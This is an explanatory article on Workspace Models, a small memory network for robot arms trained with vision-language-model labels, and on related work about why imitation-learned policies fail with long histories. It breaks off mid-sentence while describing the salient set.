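# Workspace Models: a small robot memory trained by vision-language models

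## What did the researchers report?

A Workspace Model is a small neural network that gives a robot a memory of what its camera has shown. In *Workspace Models*, Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained such networks with the help of vision-language models (VLMs), large AI models that take images and text and answer in text. During training, the VLMs do the slow work of going through recordings of a task and marking what a robot would need to remember. The VLMs don't run when the robot acts. The small network provides the memory, and a second small network uses it to choose the robot's movements. Across four tasks, three simulated and one on a real arm, robots with this memory succeeded in about 92 percent of attempts, compared with 67 percent for the next best method the team tried. Each round of planning took about 49 milliseconds.

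### Five cubes and a button

One of the simulated tasks, CubeDrop, shows most plainly why a robot would need a memory. To succeed, a robot arm has to put exactly five cubes into a bowl and then press a green button to signal that it has finished. Each cube becomes invisible once it lies in the bowl. After each drop the simulator makes a cube reappear at a random spot, so the arm has to find its next target every time, and presumably the cubes on the table give no hint of the count either. The invisible cubes are artificial, but a closed drawer or a tall box also hides its contents, and the team's other tasks include both.

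At each time step, the robot receives an observation consisting of one camera image and the state of its joints or gripper. In CubeDrop, the observation contains the positions of the next cube and the hand, but nothing about the cubes already in the bowl.

A policy is the network that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. For this arm, each movement is a list of seven numbers that set the hand's position and orientation and open or close the gripper. The policy outputs these lists twenty times a second.

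The policy learns from demonstrations, which are recordings of the task done correctly. Each one is a sequence of observations paired with the actions that followed them. For CubeDrop, the team used 272 demonstrations produced by a script. The script had access to the true state of the simulation, including things the camera image does not show, so it always had the count available, unlike the policy.

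Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions when it receives the recorded observations. It needs no description of the goal and no reward for success. It also cannot convey why the demonstrator did something, which matters a good deal in CubeDrop.

Policies of this type usually predict an action chunk, a short run of future actions, all at once. The CubeDrop policy predicts sixteen steps, carries out eight, and then plans again from what the camera currently shows. At twenty steps a second, it plans 0.8 seconds ahead and makes a new plan every 0.4 seconds.

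To produce the chunk, the team used a Diffusion Policy, a design that Chi and colleagues introduced in 2023. During training, the procedure takes a chunk from a demonstration, adds random noise to it, and has the network predict which noise it added, given the observation. To act, the policy starts from a chunk of pure random numbers and cleans it up in a hundred small steps. Each step has the form

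A(k−1) = α · [A(k) − γ · ε(A(k), O, k) + fresh noise]

where A(k) is the chunk with k cleaning steps still to go, O is the observation, ε is the network's estimate of the noise, and α and γ are constants that set the size of the step. The attraction of this roundabout procedure is that it copes with situations where the demonstrations show two different good actions. A network that simply averaged them would send the hand to a useless point in between. A Diffusion Policy settles on one or the other.

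In CubeDrop, though, the robot can only guess the right action from the current image. The image after the second drop, when it should fetch another cube, looks much like the image after the fifth, when it should press the button. Both show the gripper above a bowl that seems empty. Researchers call a task partially observable when the right action depends on something missing from the current observation. A sharper camera would not help here, because the robot needs to know how many cubes it has already dropped.

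An idealised case shows how much this hurts. Suppose the images don't show how many cubes have been dropped, and the policy decides once after each drop whether to press the button. In the demonstrations, the button press follows one drop in five, so the policy learns to press with probability 1/5. The chance that it doesn't press after any of the first four cubes and then presses after the fifth is (4/5)⁴ × 1/5, or about 8 percent, which is the best any fixed probability can achieve.

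One of Dashora and colleagues' comparison policies, the two-frame baseline, is a Diffusion Policy that receives only the current and previous images. It picked up cubes quickly and reliably, better than any of the others, but it failed mainly because it did not press the button at the right time.

CubeDrop is an artificial task, but the limited memory it exposes is common in robot policies. *Scaling Short-Term Memory of Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), which proposes a different kind of robot memory, describes most policies trained by imitation as myopic because they rely only on immediate sensory input. It gives the household examples of fetching an object that has gone out of view and turning off an appliance after a set time. Dashora and colleagues point out that the large robot models of recent years have the same limitation, since they take in either a single observation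 or a short run of recent ones.

### Where the memory comes from

Training a policy with all its earlier images as input can make it perform worse, because it tends to pick up on irrelevant details in the extra frames. Other groups have therefore run a vision-language model alongside the robot during the task, to select the few past images that matter or to keep a running summary in words.

A VLM could keep the count in CubeDrop by answering questions about images at the right moments, such as whether the gripper is above the bowl. Some VLMs can also point, returning the coordinates of an object in the image. But a VLM is large, and each answer takes time on an arm that needs a new plan every 0.4 seconds. It also costs money, because either the robot has to carry an expensive graphics processor or its owner has to pay for each query to a model elsewhere.

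Dashora and colleagues moved this work to the training stage. They reasoned that demonstrations are hard to collect in large numbers and computing on a moving robot has to stay light, but before deployment a laboratory can use as much computing as it likes on the recordings it already has. So the VLMs label the demonstrations once, and a small network learns to retain what they marked.

The Workspace Model stores its memory in a latent vector, a list of numbers that a neural network computes as its internal summary of an input. Training determines what each number represents. The team calls its vector, which has several hundred numbers, the workspace token. The model computes a new token at every time step from all the observations so far, and the token is the same length after the fifth cube as before the first.

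For CubeDrop, the workspace token has to cover past visits to the bowl as well as the cube the arm should pick up now. The VLMs mark the moments at the bowl, and these accumulate in the token over the attempt. The number of cubes is implicit in how many moments the token holds, and the network is not trained to predict the count directly. The policy is still a Diffusion Policy trained by imitation, but it receives the last few workspace tokens and the state of the robot's body instead of camera images.

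### Who did the work, and when

Six people wrote the paper, four at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and two at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Nitish Dashora, a doctoral student at MIT, and Douglas Chen of Carnegie Mellon led the project. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT and Max Simchowitz of Carnegie Mellon advised it equally. The paper also credits Simchowitz and Dashora with developing the project's direction and the network's architecture. The other two authors are Idan Shenfeld and John Marangola, both of MIT.

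Researchers from MIT and Carnegie Mellon posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv on 17 September 2026, according to WATTBA's *Robotarm onthoudt wat hij niet meer ziet en reageert toch snel* (2026), a Dutch news report. The manuscript is dated 18 September. WATTBA is also the only source for the team's presentation of the work at the Conference on Robot Learning in November. MIT announced the work on 1 December, more than ten weeks after the preprint appeared, in Shipps's *A new form of memory helps robots learn complex skills* (2026), which described the method for a general audience. Other outlets covered it the next day.

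Dashora explained the motive for the work to Shipps in the announcement. More and more people use frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models, to power robots, "but they take a long time to run." A lighter, more compact system might be the better route if robots are one day to outperform people.

Two phrases in the announcement could mislead someone who reads nothing else. MIT and Carnegie Mellon developed the small memory network and the way of training it, but a picture caption describes the vision-language models (VLMs) as "developed at MIT and Carnegie Mellon University". The team used existing VLMs, which WATTBA identifies as Qwen3-VL-8B from the Chinese company Alibaba and MolmoPoint from the American research institute Ai2. In the paper, the researchers finish the Workspace Model and freeze it, so that it no longer changes, before they train the policy on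 the demonstrations with the workspace tokens as input. Shipps writes that the Workspace Model "trains" the policy, but in CubeDrop the arm learns to grasp from the demonstrations, not from the memory network.

### The name, and the comparison with muscle memory

The name comes from psychology. In a footnote, Dashora and colleagues credit Global Workspace Theory as their inspiration, citing the psychologist Bernard Baars, who developed it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who adapted it for machine learning. According to Baars, many specialised processes run in the mind at once without our being aware of them. At any moment, a small selection of their contents enters a shared workspace that all the processes can draw on, and those contents are what we are conscious of.

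The robot researchers took over only a part of this, the idea of a bottleneck: a small store that holds just the information relevant to deciding, remembering and perceiving. One vector of fixed length, placed between the whole camera history and the policy, is a bottleneck in that sense. The rest of the theory has no counterpart in the system. No crowd of processes competes for room in the vector, only one policy draws on it when the robot acts, and the paper makes no claim about consciousness. (Roboticists also use "workspace" for the region of space that an arm can reach. That meaning is older and has nothing to do with this one.)

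Shipps offers another comparison, writing that the VLMs pass a kind of muscle memory to the lighter model, so that the robot can place a block "without much thought". The comparison is fair with respect to speed, because the robot in CubeDrop does not query a large model about the bowl before each movement, much as a practised typist does not reason about where the keys are. That work was done during training, so the trained networks only have to react.

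The term "muscle memory" works much less well as a description of what the robot remembers. In *Большая ИИ-модель обучает «мышечную память» роботов, чтобы они стали быстрее и точнее*, a report for the Russian popular-science site TechInsider, Губайловский says the term is not a metaphor here and explains it through human memory. Declarative memory stores facts and events. Procedural memory stores skills, such as riding a bicycle or typing without looking at the keys, and is what people usually mean by muscle memory. The two depend on different brain structures, so a person with damage to the hippocampus can lose the ability to remember new events but still learn new skills.

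That distinction is useful, but it counts against the comparison. The skill is grasping a cube and carrying it to the bowl, and the two-frame baseline has it without a Workspace Model. This baseline is the closest match in CubeDrop to the patient with the damaged hippocampus, because it moves well but has no record of what it did half a minute ago. The number of cubes dropped into the bowl during an attempt is a fact about recent events. It changes with every drop and resets to zero when the next attempt begins. The network's learned ability to pick out such events and keep them does resemble a skill, since it is stored in the network's fixed connections and carries over from one attempt to the next.

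## Why can a robot do worse when it is shown its whole past?

In CubeDrop, the images recorded since the attempt began show every visit to the bowl, so they contain the count that the arm's policy lacked. But when Dashora and colleagues gave a Diffusion Policy the full history, it succeeded in 0 percent of attempts. Researchers working on self-driving cars had found the same problem years earlier, and much of the explanation comes from them.

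### Cues that hold only in the demonstrations

Imitation learning scores a policy on how well it predicts the demonstrator's actions, so any regularity in the recordings can raise the score. Some of these regularities are spurious correlations, which link the input to the action without being the reason for it. Suppose the script that demonstrates CubeDrop always takes about eight seconds per cube. A policy that sees the whole history could learn to press the button after forty seconds, and it would nearly always be right on the demonstrations. But if the arm misses a grasp and loses eight seconds, the policy will press the button with four cubes in the bowl instead of five. The two-frame baseline can't learn this rule, because two frames don't show how long the arm has been working.

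Causal confusion occurs when a policy treats something that merely accompanies an action, or results from it, as the action's cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a network that learns to drive from images of the windshield and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. This rule fits the recordings very well but is useless on the road, because the light stays off until the network brakes. With the dashboard covered, the network has to respond to pedestrians in the road instead.

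The three researchers also produced the effect on purpose by printing the player's previous move as a small number in a corner of the screen in the video game Pong. A policy trained with the number predicted unseen demonstrations better than one trained without it, but scored worse when it played.

Past frames have much the same effect as that number, since they show what the demonstrator was just doing. de Haan and colleagues point to an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game, where one policy saw the car's past positions and another did not. The policy with the history was better at predicting held-out recordings but drove worse. It covered little more than half the distance (144.92 against 268.95) and had almost twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

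In copycat behaviour, the misleading cue is the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. The recorded action is "brake" at every step until the light changes, then "throttle" until the end. A policy that repeats the last action is wrong only at the step where the driver switches, so it is 99.5 percent accurate on a 200-step recording. In a real car, it would keep braking and never leave the light. The team expected copycat behaviour wherever actions change slowly and the policy can work out the previous action from its input, and most robot arms meet both conditions.

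To look for copying, Wen and colleagues trained policies on two successive observations for six simulated bodies. They measured how well a small separate network could predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. In all six cases, the policies' actions were easier to predict than those of the experts they had learned from. For the humanoid figure, the network's prediction error was about a fortieth of its error for the expert. One walking figure fell over because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some policies for a running figure never started to move. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting because the policies' error is also low on held-out recordings.

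However, copying is probably not why a Diffusion Policy does worse. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar predictability test on three simulated tasks. Older policies, which output one best guess, copied as expected. Diffusion Policies had the opposite fault. Their next action was roughly 10 to 100 times less predictable from the previous one than the expert's was.

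The Stanford team's remedy, past-token prediction, makes the policy output the actions it has already taken along with the ones to come. It can get the past actions right only if it retains what the old frames show about them. To save computing, the team first trained the image encoder, which turns images into numbers, on short histories, then froze it and trained the rest of the policy on long ones. When the robot acts, the policy can also generate several candidate chunks and choose the one whose reconstructed past best matches what the arm did.

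This policy succeeded in an average of 70 percent of attempts across four real tasks, including counting two scoops and swapping one mug for another. A policy without history succeeded in 15 percent, and one with history but without the extra training target was close to zero on three of the four tasks. So the policy could use its history, at least over the sixteen past steps it was given, once its training forced it to.

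### A slip stays in the history

These false cues do harm mainly because the robot's own attempts don't look like the demonstrations. The policy makes small mistakes that the demonstrator didn't. If the gripper is slightly misplaced, the image is slightly unlike any in the training data, so the next action is a little worse and the arm drifts further off. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the standard terms covariate shift for the mismatch between the situations in training and those the policy's actions lead to, and compounding error for the drift.

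A simple calculation in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows why long tasks suffer most. Suppose the policy makes its first mistake at any given step with probability ε and is completely lost from then on. Over H steps, the expected number of lost steps is

A robot that is shown its whole past keeps seeing its first mistake until the task ends, and those histories may look unlike the ones it was trained on. If the robot has a probability ε of making a mistake at each of H steps, and its first mistake comes at step t, then H − t + 1 steps are affected, including the mistake itself. The expected number of affected steps is Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (H − t + 1), summed over t = 1 to H, which is roughly εH²/2 when mistakes are rare.

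At a rate of one mistake per thousand steps, a 100-step task loses about 5 steps and a 200-step task loses about 19, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. Robot arms can do even worse, because errors in continuous movements can grow exponentially with the length of the task, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025).

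A policy with a short memory can recover from a mistake. If the arm in CubeDrop misses a cube and rises again, the next pair of images shows an empty gripper above a table with a cube on it, and the demonstrations contain many such images. A policy with the full history keeps the missed grasp in its input until the attempt ends. If no demonstration contains a missed grasp, every input from then on is unlike anything in its training.

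Dashora and colleagues built a toy task to isolate the effect of history length. An agent starts at position 0 on a line and has to reach either −1 or +1 at time step L. It sees the goal only once, at a random step between 1 and L. To be sure of succeeding, it needs a history at least L steps long, nearly all of which is irrelevant. The task has no images or gripper, and an agent that guessed would be right half the time.

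In one experiment, policies trained on the full history succeeded less often as L grew, and their success appeared to level off even with more demonstrations. This suggests that collecting more data may be a poor solution. But the experiment covers a single artificial task, and two other studies, one with a real robot and one in simulation, found that more demonstrations did help.

### Too many possible pasts

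*BPP* (Big Picture Policies), by Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, Google DeepMind and Princeton, gives the fullest diagnosis of this problem. They posted the paper in February 2026, and a revised version appeared at a robotics conference in Sydney that July under the title *Long-Context Robot Imitation Learning by Focusing on Key History Frames*.

They attribute the problem to coverage, meaning how many of the possible histories the demonstrations include. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the task. If every grasp could only succeed or fail, ten grasps would allow 1,024 sequences and twenty would allow more than a million, and camera images differ in many more ways than that. The team had between 200 and 900 demonstrations per task. Human operators also tend to record clean runs, so histories that follow a mistake are most often missing.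 *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (November 2026) cites this diagnosis to explain why a longer window of observations doesn't guarantee better performance.

Sobol Mark and colleagues tested the idea on three simulated tasks that no policy can solve from the current image alone:

- Ingredient-Insertion, a forerunner of CubeDrop, asks the robot to put two lemons into a bowl, where they become invisible, and then press a button.
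- In Fixed-Password, the robot types 1112134 on a grid of nine buttons whose positions change with every attempt.
- In Variable-Password, it types a given four-digit code on three buttons.

The researchers gave their plain-history policy the current image and four or five earlier ones, taken at regular intervals. For comparison, they trained an oracle, a policy that received the true state of the task, such as the number of buttons pressed so far. The plain-history policy did much worse than the oracle but did not fail completely, which surprised the researchers because plain history had done so badly in earlier work.

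Part of the reason turned out to be the action chunk. The team trained one plain-history policy to predict 10 future actions at a time and another to predict 50. They then trained a classifier to read the number of pressed buttons off each policy's internal features. On unseen expert demonstrations it did well with both. On recordings of the policies' own attempts, its error rose 7.2-fold with the short chunks, to near-random accuracy, and 2.9-fold with the long ones. (A caption in the paper calls these figures decreases. A 2.9-fold fall in accuracy would leave at most 34 percent, though, and the team reports 86 percent.)

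Success followed the same pattern. Short chunks made the plain-history policy much less successful but hardly affected the oracle. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) offers another explanation for why chunks help, which is that the later actions in a chunk are based on an earlier observation, made when the robot had drifted less. That can't fully explain the benefit here, because a policy that learned to predict 50 actions but carried out only 10 before planning again still did much better than one that had learned to predict 10. Learning to predict further ahead seems to have improved what the network learned about the history.

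Sobol Mark and colleagues then trained the image encoder in Fixed-Password to predict the true number of buttons pressed, alongside its normal task. That number is exactly what the policy needs to remember. Accuracy in predicting it rose on unseen expert demonstrations, but on the policy's own attempts it fell from 86 percent to 18 percent, not far above the 14 percent expected from guessing among seven possible counts. Task success, which in the password tasks means the share of digits entered correctly, dropped from 55.5 percent to 19.0 percent, or from almost four right digits out of seven to little more than one.

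The extra training apparently taught the encoder to infer the count from cues that were reliable only in the demonstrations. The team concludes that coverage is the bottleneck and that a better training target won't remove it. One task is thin evidence for such a general claim, and the result is hard to reconcile with the success of Workspace Models, which also use labelled demonstrations to learn what to retain. The result does show convincingly that a network can track the history correctly in every expert recording and still fail to track it when the robot is acting on its own.

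### Keeping only the frames that matter

If the demonstrations can't cover all histories, the policy can be given an input that varies less. Sobol Mark and colleagues give the example of adding two spoonfuls of sugar to coffee. A robot may miss the sugar once, twice or not at all, and the full history looks different in each case, but the moment when sugar falls into the cup looks much the same. BPP therefore gives the policy its current observation and a handful of keyframes, which are past frames in which something relevant to the task happened.

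For each task, the team first wrote a short definition of what counts as relevant. In Marshmallows, a real two-armed robot has to move exactly two handfuls of marshmallows into a red bowl and then press a button. The keyframes there are the moments when marshmallows drop into the bowl. In a search through drawers, the keyframes are the moments when a drawer has just opened.

Once a second, the system sends the current wrist-camera image and the one from the previous query to Gemini 3 Pro, a large VLM that runs on Google's servers. It prompts the model for a yes-or-no answer on whether the event has just happened. The team used the same procedure to label the demonstrations and to run the robot.

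An event often lasts longer than a second, so a single drop may produce several yeses in a row. The rising-edge rule keeps a frame only if the answer is yes now and was no the time before:

K = { t : φ(t) = 1 and φ(t−1) = 0 }

Here φ(t) is 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no", and K is the set of keyframe times. If the answers at seconds 11 to 14 are "no", "yes", "yes", "no", the system stores the frame from second 12 and ignores the one from second 13. The system counts two drops separately only if at least one "no" comes between them.

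Gemini takes 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer, and the arm keeps moving in the meantime. A policy trained with instant keyframes would rely on information that isn't available yet when the robot acts. During training, the team therefore withholds each keyframe until it is 3 seconds old, so the frame from second 12 becomes available at second 15. When the robot acts, the policy uses whichever keyframes have arrived. Because 3 seconds is the low end of the actual delay, some keyframes will arrive later than they did in training.

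### What the keyframes achieved

The team compared BPP on four real tasks with a policy that sees only the current observation, the plain-history policy, and its own version of past-token prediction. The figures are percentages:

| Task | BPP | Past-token prediction | Plain history | Current observation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshmallows | 65 | 35 | 25 | 40 |
| Mug Replacement | 60 | 40 | 5 | 0 |
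| Drawer Search | 33.3 | 0 | 0 | 11.1 |
| Stacking Puzzle | 56 | 52 | 21 | 6.5 |
| Average | 53.6 | 31.8 | 12.8 | 14.4 |

The abstract's claim of "70% higher success rates" compares the averages of BPP and past-token prediction. The increase is relative, since BPP's 53.6 is about 69 percent more than past-token prediction's 31.8, a difference of 22 percentage points. In the Stacking Puzzle, the robot has to take apart a stack of three coloured pieces and rebuild it in the original order. That row gives the share of pieces placed correctly, not a success rate. BPP and past-token prediction each completed the whole puzzle in 2 of 18 attempts. Without that row, BPP's lead is larger, with an average of about 53 percent compared with 25 for past-token prediction.

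The policies also failed in different ways. With only the current observation, the robot opened and closed the same drawer over and over, or pressed the button after one handful. With plain history, it moved clumsily, missing grasps and stalling in front of open drawers. In Marshmallows, it sometimes made the motion of dropping a handful with nothing in its gripper, as if replaying a demonstration.

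Past-token prediction helped where past movements show how far the task has progressed, as in Mug Replacement. But in Drawer Search, the arm pulls away from a drawer the same way whether the drawer was empty or the grasp failed, so the robot can't tell which happened by remembering the movement.

BPP's own failures came mostly from situations that no operator had demonstrated, such as a key dropped inside a drawer. VLM errors were rarer. In Marshmallows, the VLM sometimes counted a drop when the gripper was empty, and the robot pressed the button too early. The prompt makes this mistake more likely because it instructs the VLM to answer yes whenever the gripper is open above the bowl and was closed before. Delay affected some Mug Replacement attempts, where the robot had to act on an event that had just happened. When the team replaced the VLM's choices in that task with the first frame of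 each attempt, which contains all the necessary information, success rose from 60 to 70 percent.

In simulation, BPP beat every method except the oracle on all three tasks, and it also beat the oracle on Variable-Password. The team guesses that images of past key presses are easier to learn from than a bare count. Past-token prediction did about as well as plain history on both password tasks, but not on Ingredient-Insertion. To predict its past movements in that task, the policy has to remember where each lemon lay, and those positions have no bearing on how many lemons are in the bowl.

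An experiment on Mug Replacement tests the coverage diagnosis more directly than the others. The team had 900 demonstrations of this task but used only 200 in the main comparison. As they added more, the plain-history policy at first got worse, probably because the operators' habits differed, but it eventually matched BPP. We would expect this if the problem was histories missing from the training data. It also means that keyframes help partly by reducing the number of demonstrations needed.

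### Long histories that did work

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues at MIT have since argued, in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026), that the field gave up on plain history too soon. They trained close to 200 policies, varying the length of the history, the number of demonstrations and the network design. They included the Marshmallows task, on a different robot. Their policies for that task, given 92 successive frames and no keyframes, reached a high success rate over 20 attempts after training on 100 demonstrations. Sobol Mark and colleagues had used 250 demonstrations, and their plain-history policy, given four past frames spread over 12 seconds, succeeded in a quarter of its attempts.

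The two set-ups differ in too many ways to tell which difference determined the outcome. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the task is forgiving, because even a badly aimed grasp into a bowl full of marshmallows picks up at least one.

Their simulated tasks give a better idea of where long histories go wrong. In one, the robot pushes a block to the centre of a table, withdraws, then has to push it back to whichever of two sides it came from. The team scored the pushing and the remembering separately. With 24 demonstrations, policies with long histories often failed to complete the pushes, but usually chose the correct side when they did. The long history had therefore mostly impaired the pushing rather than the memory, and with 48 demonstrations the policies did both. When the robot could grasp the object instead of pushing it, 12 demonstrations were enough for reasonable results.

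The network's design also mattered. A common design joins all the frames into one long list of numbers, which adjusts the layers of the policy. Agarwal and colleagues got better results with cross-attention, which keeps the time steps separate and lets the policy weigh them individually. The advantage appeared with long histories and few demonstrations, and shrank as the data grew. Dashora and colleagues' Diffusion Policies use the common design, so their full-history version may have failed partly because of it.

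The two teams' findings conflict on one point, whether freezing the image encoder helps. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that freezing it, as Torne and colleagues did, lowered plain history's score on Fixed-Password from 55.5 to 43.5 percent, while Agarwal and colleagues found that freezing generally helped.

The MIT results show that history doesn't always hurt performance, but they don't solve the problem of robot memory. Each success rate comes from a single training run, the block has only two places to return to, and the team used only fairly recent, unbroken stretches of the past. The team also acknowledges that a policy that takes in 92 images at every decision is slow to run.

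BPP needs far fewer images, but it can't run without access to a large VLM. Sobol Mark and colleagues suggested distilling the keyframe detector into a faster model. Seven months later, Dashora and colleagues did something similar, and one of the baselines they compared it with was modelled on BPP.

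## How do vision-language models mark what is worth remembering?

The vision-language models (VLMs) find the moments worth remembering, but a person first decides what kind of moment to look for. For each task, Dashora and colleagues wrote a short description of the task and three prompts. One prompt is a yes-or-no question that detects an event. Another names an object to point to when the event happens, and the last names an object to point to throughout the recording. In CubeDrop, the prompts are:

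- **Event question:** "Is the black gripper above the gray bowl?"
- **Object at the event:** "gray bowl"
- **Object in the present:** "yellow block"

Qwen3-VL answers the question, and MolmoPoint-8B points to the objects. A third network, DINOv3, divides each camera image into small square patches and represents each one by a vector of numbers. The procedure keeps the patches that the points fall on. For every time step, it outputs a salient set, which holds the few past and present patches that the robot needs at that moment. During training, the Workspace Model has to compress its observations into a token from which another network can rebuild this set.

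### One frame at a time

Each query to Qwen3-VL uses a template that combines a single camera image with the time step number, the task description and the event question. The template includes the instruction "Look ONLY at this single frame" and a request for a one-word answer, yes or no.

In the MIT announcement, Shipps writes that one of the two VLMs is there "to review videos". That description is fair, since the model works through recordings, but it sees only one frame at a time. The team chose this restriction. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says the model accepts both images and video, including long sequences of either.

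Judging single frames keeps each query short, but the question has to be about something a still image can show. "Is the gripper above the bowl?" meets that condition. The question for BalanceBar, another of the simulated tasks, fits it less well. The robot gets two attempts to lift a bar level without knowing where its weight is concentrated, and the VLM has to judge whether the gripper is raising the bar vertically by its midpoint and has not yet lifted it far off the table. A still image can't show whether the bar is rising, so the VLM must infer this from the positions of the bar and the gripper. In BPP, the keyframe method of Sobol Mark and colleagues, the VLM also receives the previous image and can compare the two.

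The CubeDrop question also doesn't mention the cube, so Qwen3-VL should answer "yes" whenever the gripper is above the bowl, even if it arrived empty. This probably does little harm in the demonstrations, because the script that produced them had access to every object's position, and there was no reason for it to send an empty gripper to the bowl. But the labels count every visit as a drop, so they don't teach the robot's memory to leave out a visit if the robot later loses a cube on the way to the bowl.

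The paper is inconsistent about how often the team queried the VLM. According to the main text, the VLM judges every frame, but the appendix gives sampling intervals of four or five time steps, depending on the task. The interval considerably affects the amount of computing. For example, a 40-second CubeDrop demonstration would contain 800 frames. Asking about every fifth frame would take 160 queries, or about 43,500 for 272 demonstrations of that length.

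Pointing requires even more queries. MolmoPoint looks for the yellow block at every other time step, which takes 400 queries for the same demonstration and roughly 109,000 for the whole set. A laboratory can run these overnight or longer, but a robot doing the same while moving would need a new answer every tenth of a second.

### From answers to events

A single visit to the bowl lasts for several sampled frames, so it normally produces several yeses. The answers also contain mistakes. When the team put the question for its real-robot task to Qwen3-VL for every frame of a recording, the answers were noisy. The labelling procedure therefore groups the yeses before it counts anything:

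1. It sorts all frames with a "yes" by time.
2. It starts a new group whenever the gap since the last "yes" is larger than a set minimum.
3. It takes the middle frame of each group as the event.
4. If there are more events than a set maximum, it keeps the earliest ones and discards the rest.

In CubeDrop, the team sampled every 5 steps, set the minimum separation to 20 steps (one second), and allowed at most 5 events. Suppose the robot visits the bowl twice, and Qwen3-VL answers "yes" at steps 40, 45, 55, 60 and 65, and again at steps 110, 115 and 120. The "no" at step 50 is a mistake, but it doesn't split the first group because the gap from 45 to 55 is only 10 steps. The gap from 65 to 110 is 45 steps, so a second group begins at 110. The middle frames of the two groups, at steps 55 and 115, give two events, one for each visit.

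The rising-edge rule from BPP keeps a frame if the answer is yes now and was no the time before. Here it would keep the frames at steps 40, 55 and 110, because the mistaken "no" makes step 55 look like the start of another visit. A robot that relied on these frames would count three cubes after dropping two, and could press the button one cube too early.

However, the paper's keyframe baseline adds a cooldown to the bare rule. The baseline is a Diffusion Policy that receives past frames picked by a VLM while the robot acts. After each keyframe, it doesn't query the VLM again until the cooldown ends. In CubeDrop, the cooldown is 30 steps, so after the keyframe at step 40, the next query comes at step 70, when the gripper has left the bowl. The baseline therefore never receives the wrong answer that the VLM would give at step 50.

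| Rule | Events in the example |
|---|---|
| Grouping, then the middle frame | 55, 115 |
| Rising edge alone | 40, 55, 110 |
| Rising edge with a 30-step cooldown | 40, 110 |

Both methods the paper compares get the count right in this example and differ only in timing. A cooldown works if it outlasts the visit and ends before the next one, so someone has to judge the right length for each task.

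Choosing the middle frame requires looking ahead. A "yes" as late as step 85 would still have belonged to the first group, so the procedure can't choose step 55 until it has all the answers up to step 85. This works with a recording, but a robot applying the same rule while acting would detect the event 1.5 seconds late. The advantage of the middle frame is that it depends less on a single early or late "yes" than the first frame does. This makes the event times more consistent and may be one reason the policies trained on these labels did well.

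Grouping protects against a false "no" in the middle of a visit, but not against an isolated false "yes". Suppose Qwen3-VL also answers "yes" at step 10, before the arm has picked up anything. The next "yes" comes 30 steps later, so the false one forms its own group and becomes an event. The demonstration would then have six events, one false and five real. The cap of five keeps the earliest events, so it would discard the fifth real visit and keep the false one, and the labels would show five events after only four cubes.

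When a new keyframe exceeds the maximum, the keyframe baseline instead drops the oldest one. That wouldn't have helped at the critical moment after the fourth cube, when the baseline would also hold five keyframes. In both methods, an early false detection must be removed before the counting starts.

### From a point to a patch

Once the procedure has settled on step 55, it sends that frame to MolmoPoint with the instruction to point to the grey bowl. Many VLMs point by writing out coordinates as text, which requires them to learn a coordinate system. Clark, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoPoint*, describe a model that selects a piece of the image instead. It does so in three stages:

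- The model scores regions of 28 by 28 pixels and selects the one that best matches the object.
- Within that region, it selects one of four squares of 14 by 14 pixels.
- Within the square, it selects one of nine positions on a three-by-three grid.

The result is accurate to about 4.7 pixels. The model can repeat the process to mark several objects, and it has a "no more points" option, which Clark and colleagues added because the model sometimes produced far too many points without it. This option matters for robot recordings because an object may be out of sight. In DrawerRecall, the third simulated task, a second robot shuts the yellow block in one of three drawers, and the robot under test has to open the right one. While the drawer is closed, the model should return no point for "yellow block".

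MolmoPoint-8B scored 70.7 percent on PointBench, a set of pointing tasks. This was the best result among the models compared, but people scored 89.1 percent. Some of the benchmark's questions require counting or spatial reasoning, so pointing to a grey bowl in a tidy simulated scene should be easier. Still, some of a hundred thousand points will be wrong, and the grouping step doesn't correct them because it handles only the yes-or-no answers.

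Small errors in a point's position hardly matter, because the next step keeps only the patch that contains the point. The procedure expresses each point as a fraction of the image's width and height and looks up the patch at that location. In the simulated tasks, DINOv3 divides the image into 49 patches, seven across and seven down, so a point 60 percent of the way across and 40 percent of the way down lies in the fifth column and third row. Each patch covers about 2 percent of the image. For the real robot, the team used a finer grid of 196 patches, each covering about half a percent.

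The salient set contains a vector of 768 numbers for each patch, which encodes more than the object's position. DINOv3 is a vision network that Siméoni, Vo and colleagues at Meta (*DINOv3*, 2025) trained on a very large collection of images without human labels. To test what its patch vectors contain, they froze the network and added only a linear predictor. From the vectors alone, the predictor could identify what kind of object a patch belonged to and estimate how far it was from the camera. In another test, they used the similarity between vectors to match the same spot on an object across different views, and DINOv3's vectors gave more reliable matches than those of any other network in the comparison.

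These results come from the largest version, which has seven billion parameters. The robots use much smaller versions, which Siméoni and colleagues trained to imitate the large one, so we can't assume that their patch vectors are equally good. Storing the vectors still makes sense, because coordinates give only the location of a bar, for example, while a patch vector can also reflect how the bar is tilted. A robot needs to know both to decide where to grasp it.

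### What stays in the set and what leaves it

The salient set contains two types of patch. An event patch records something that happened, and the procedure keeps it in the set from the time of the event until the end of the demonstration. A transient patch records where something is now and is in the set only for the current time step. In CubeDrop, the patches on the bowl are event patches and the patch on the next cube is transient.

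If E(t) is the collection of patches from all events up to time step t, and T(t) is the collection of transient patches at that step, the salient set is

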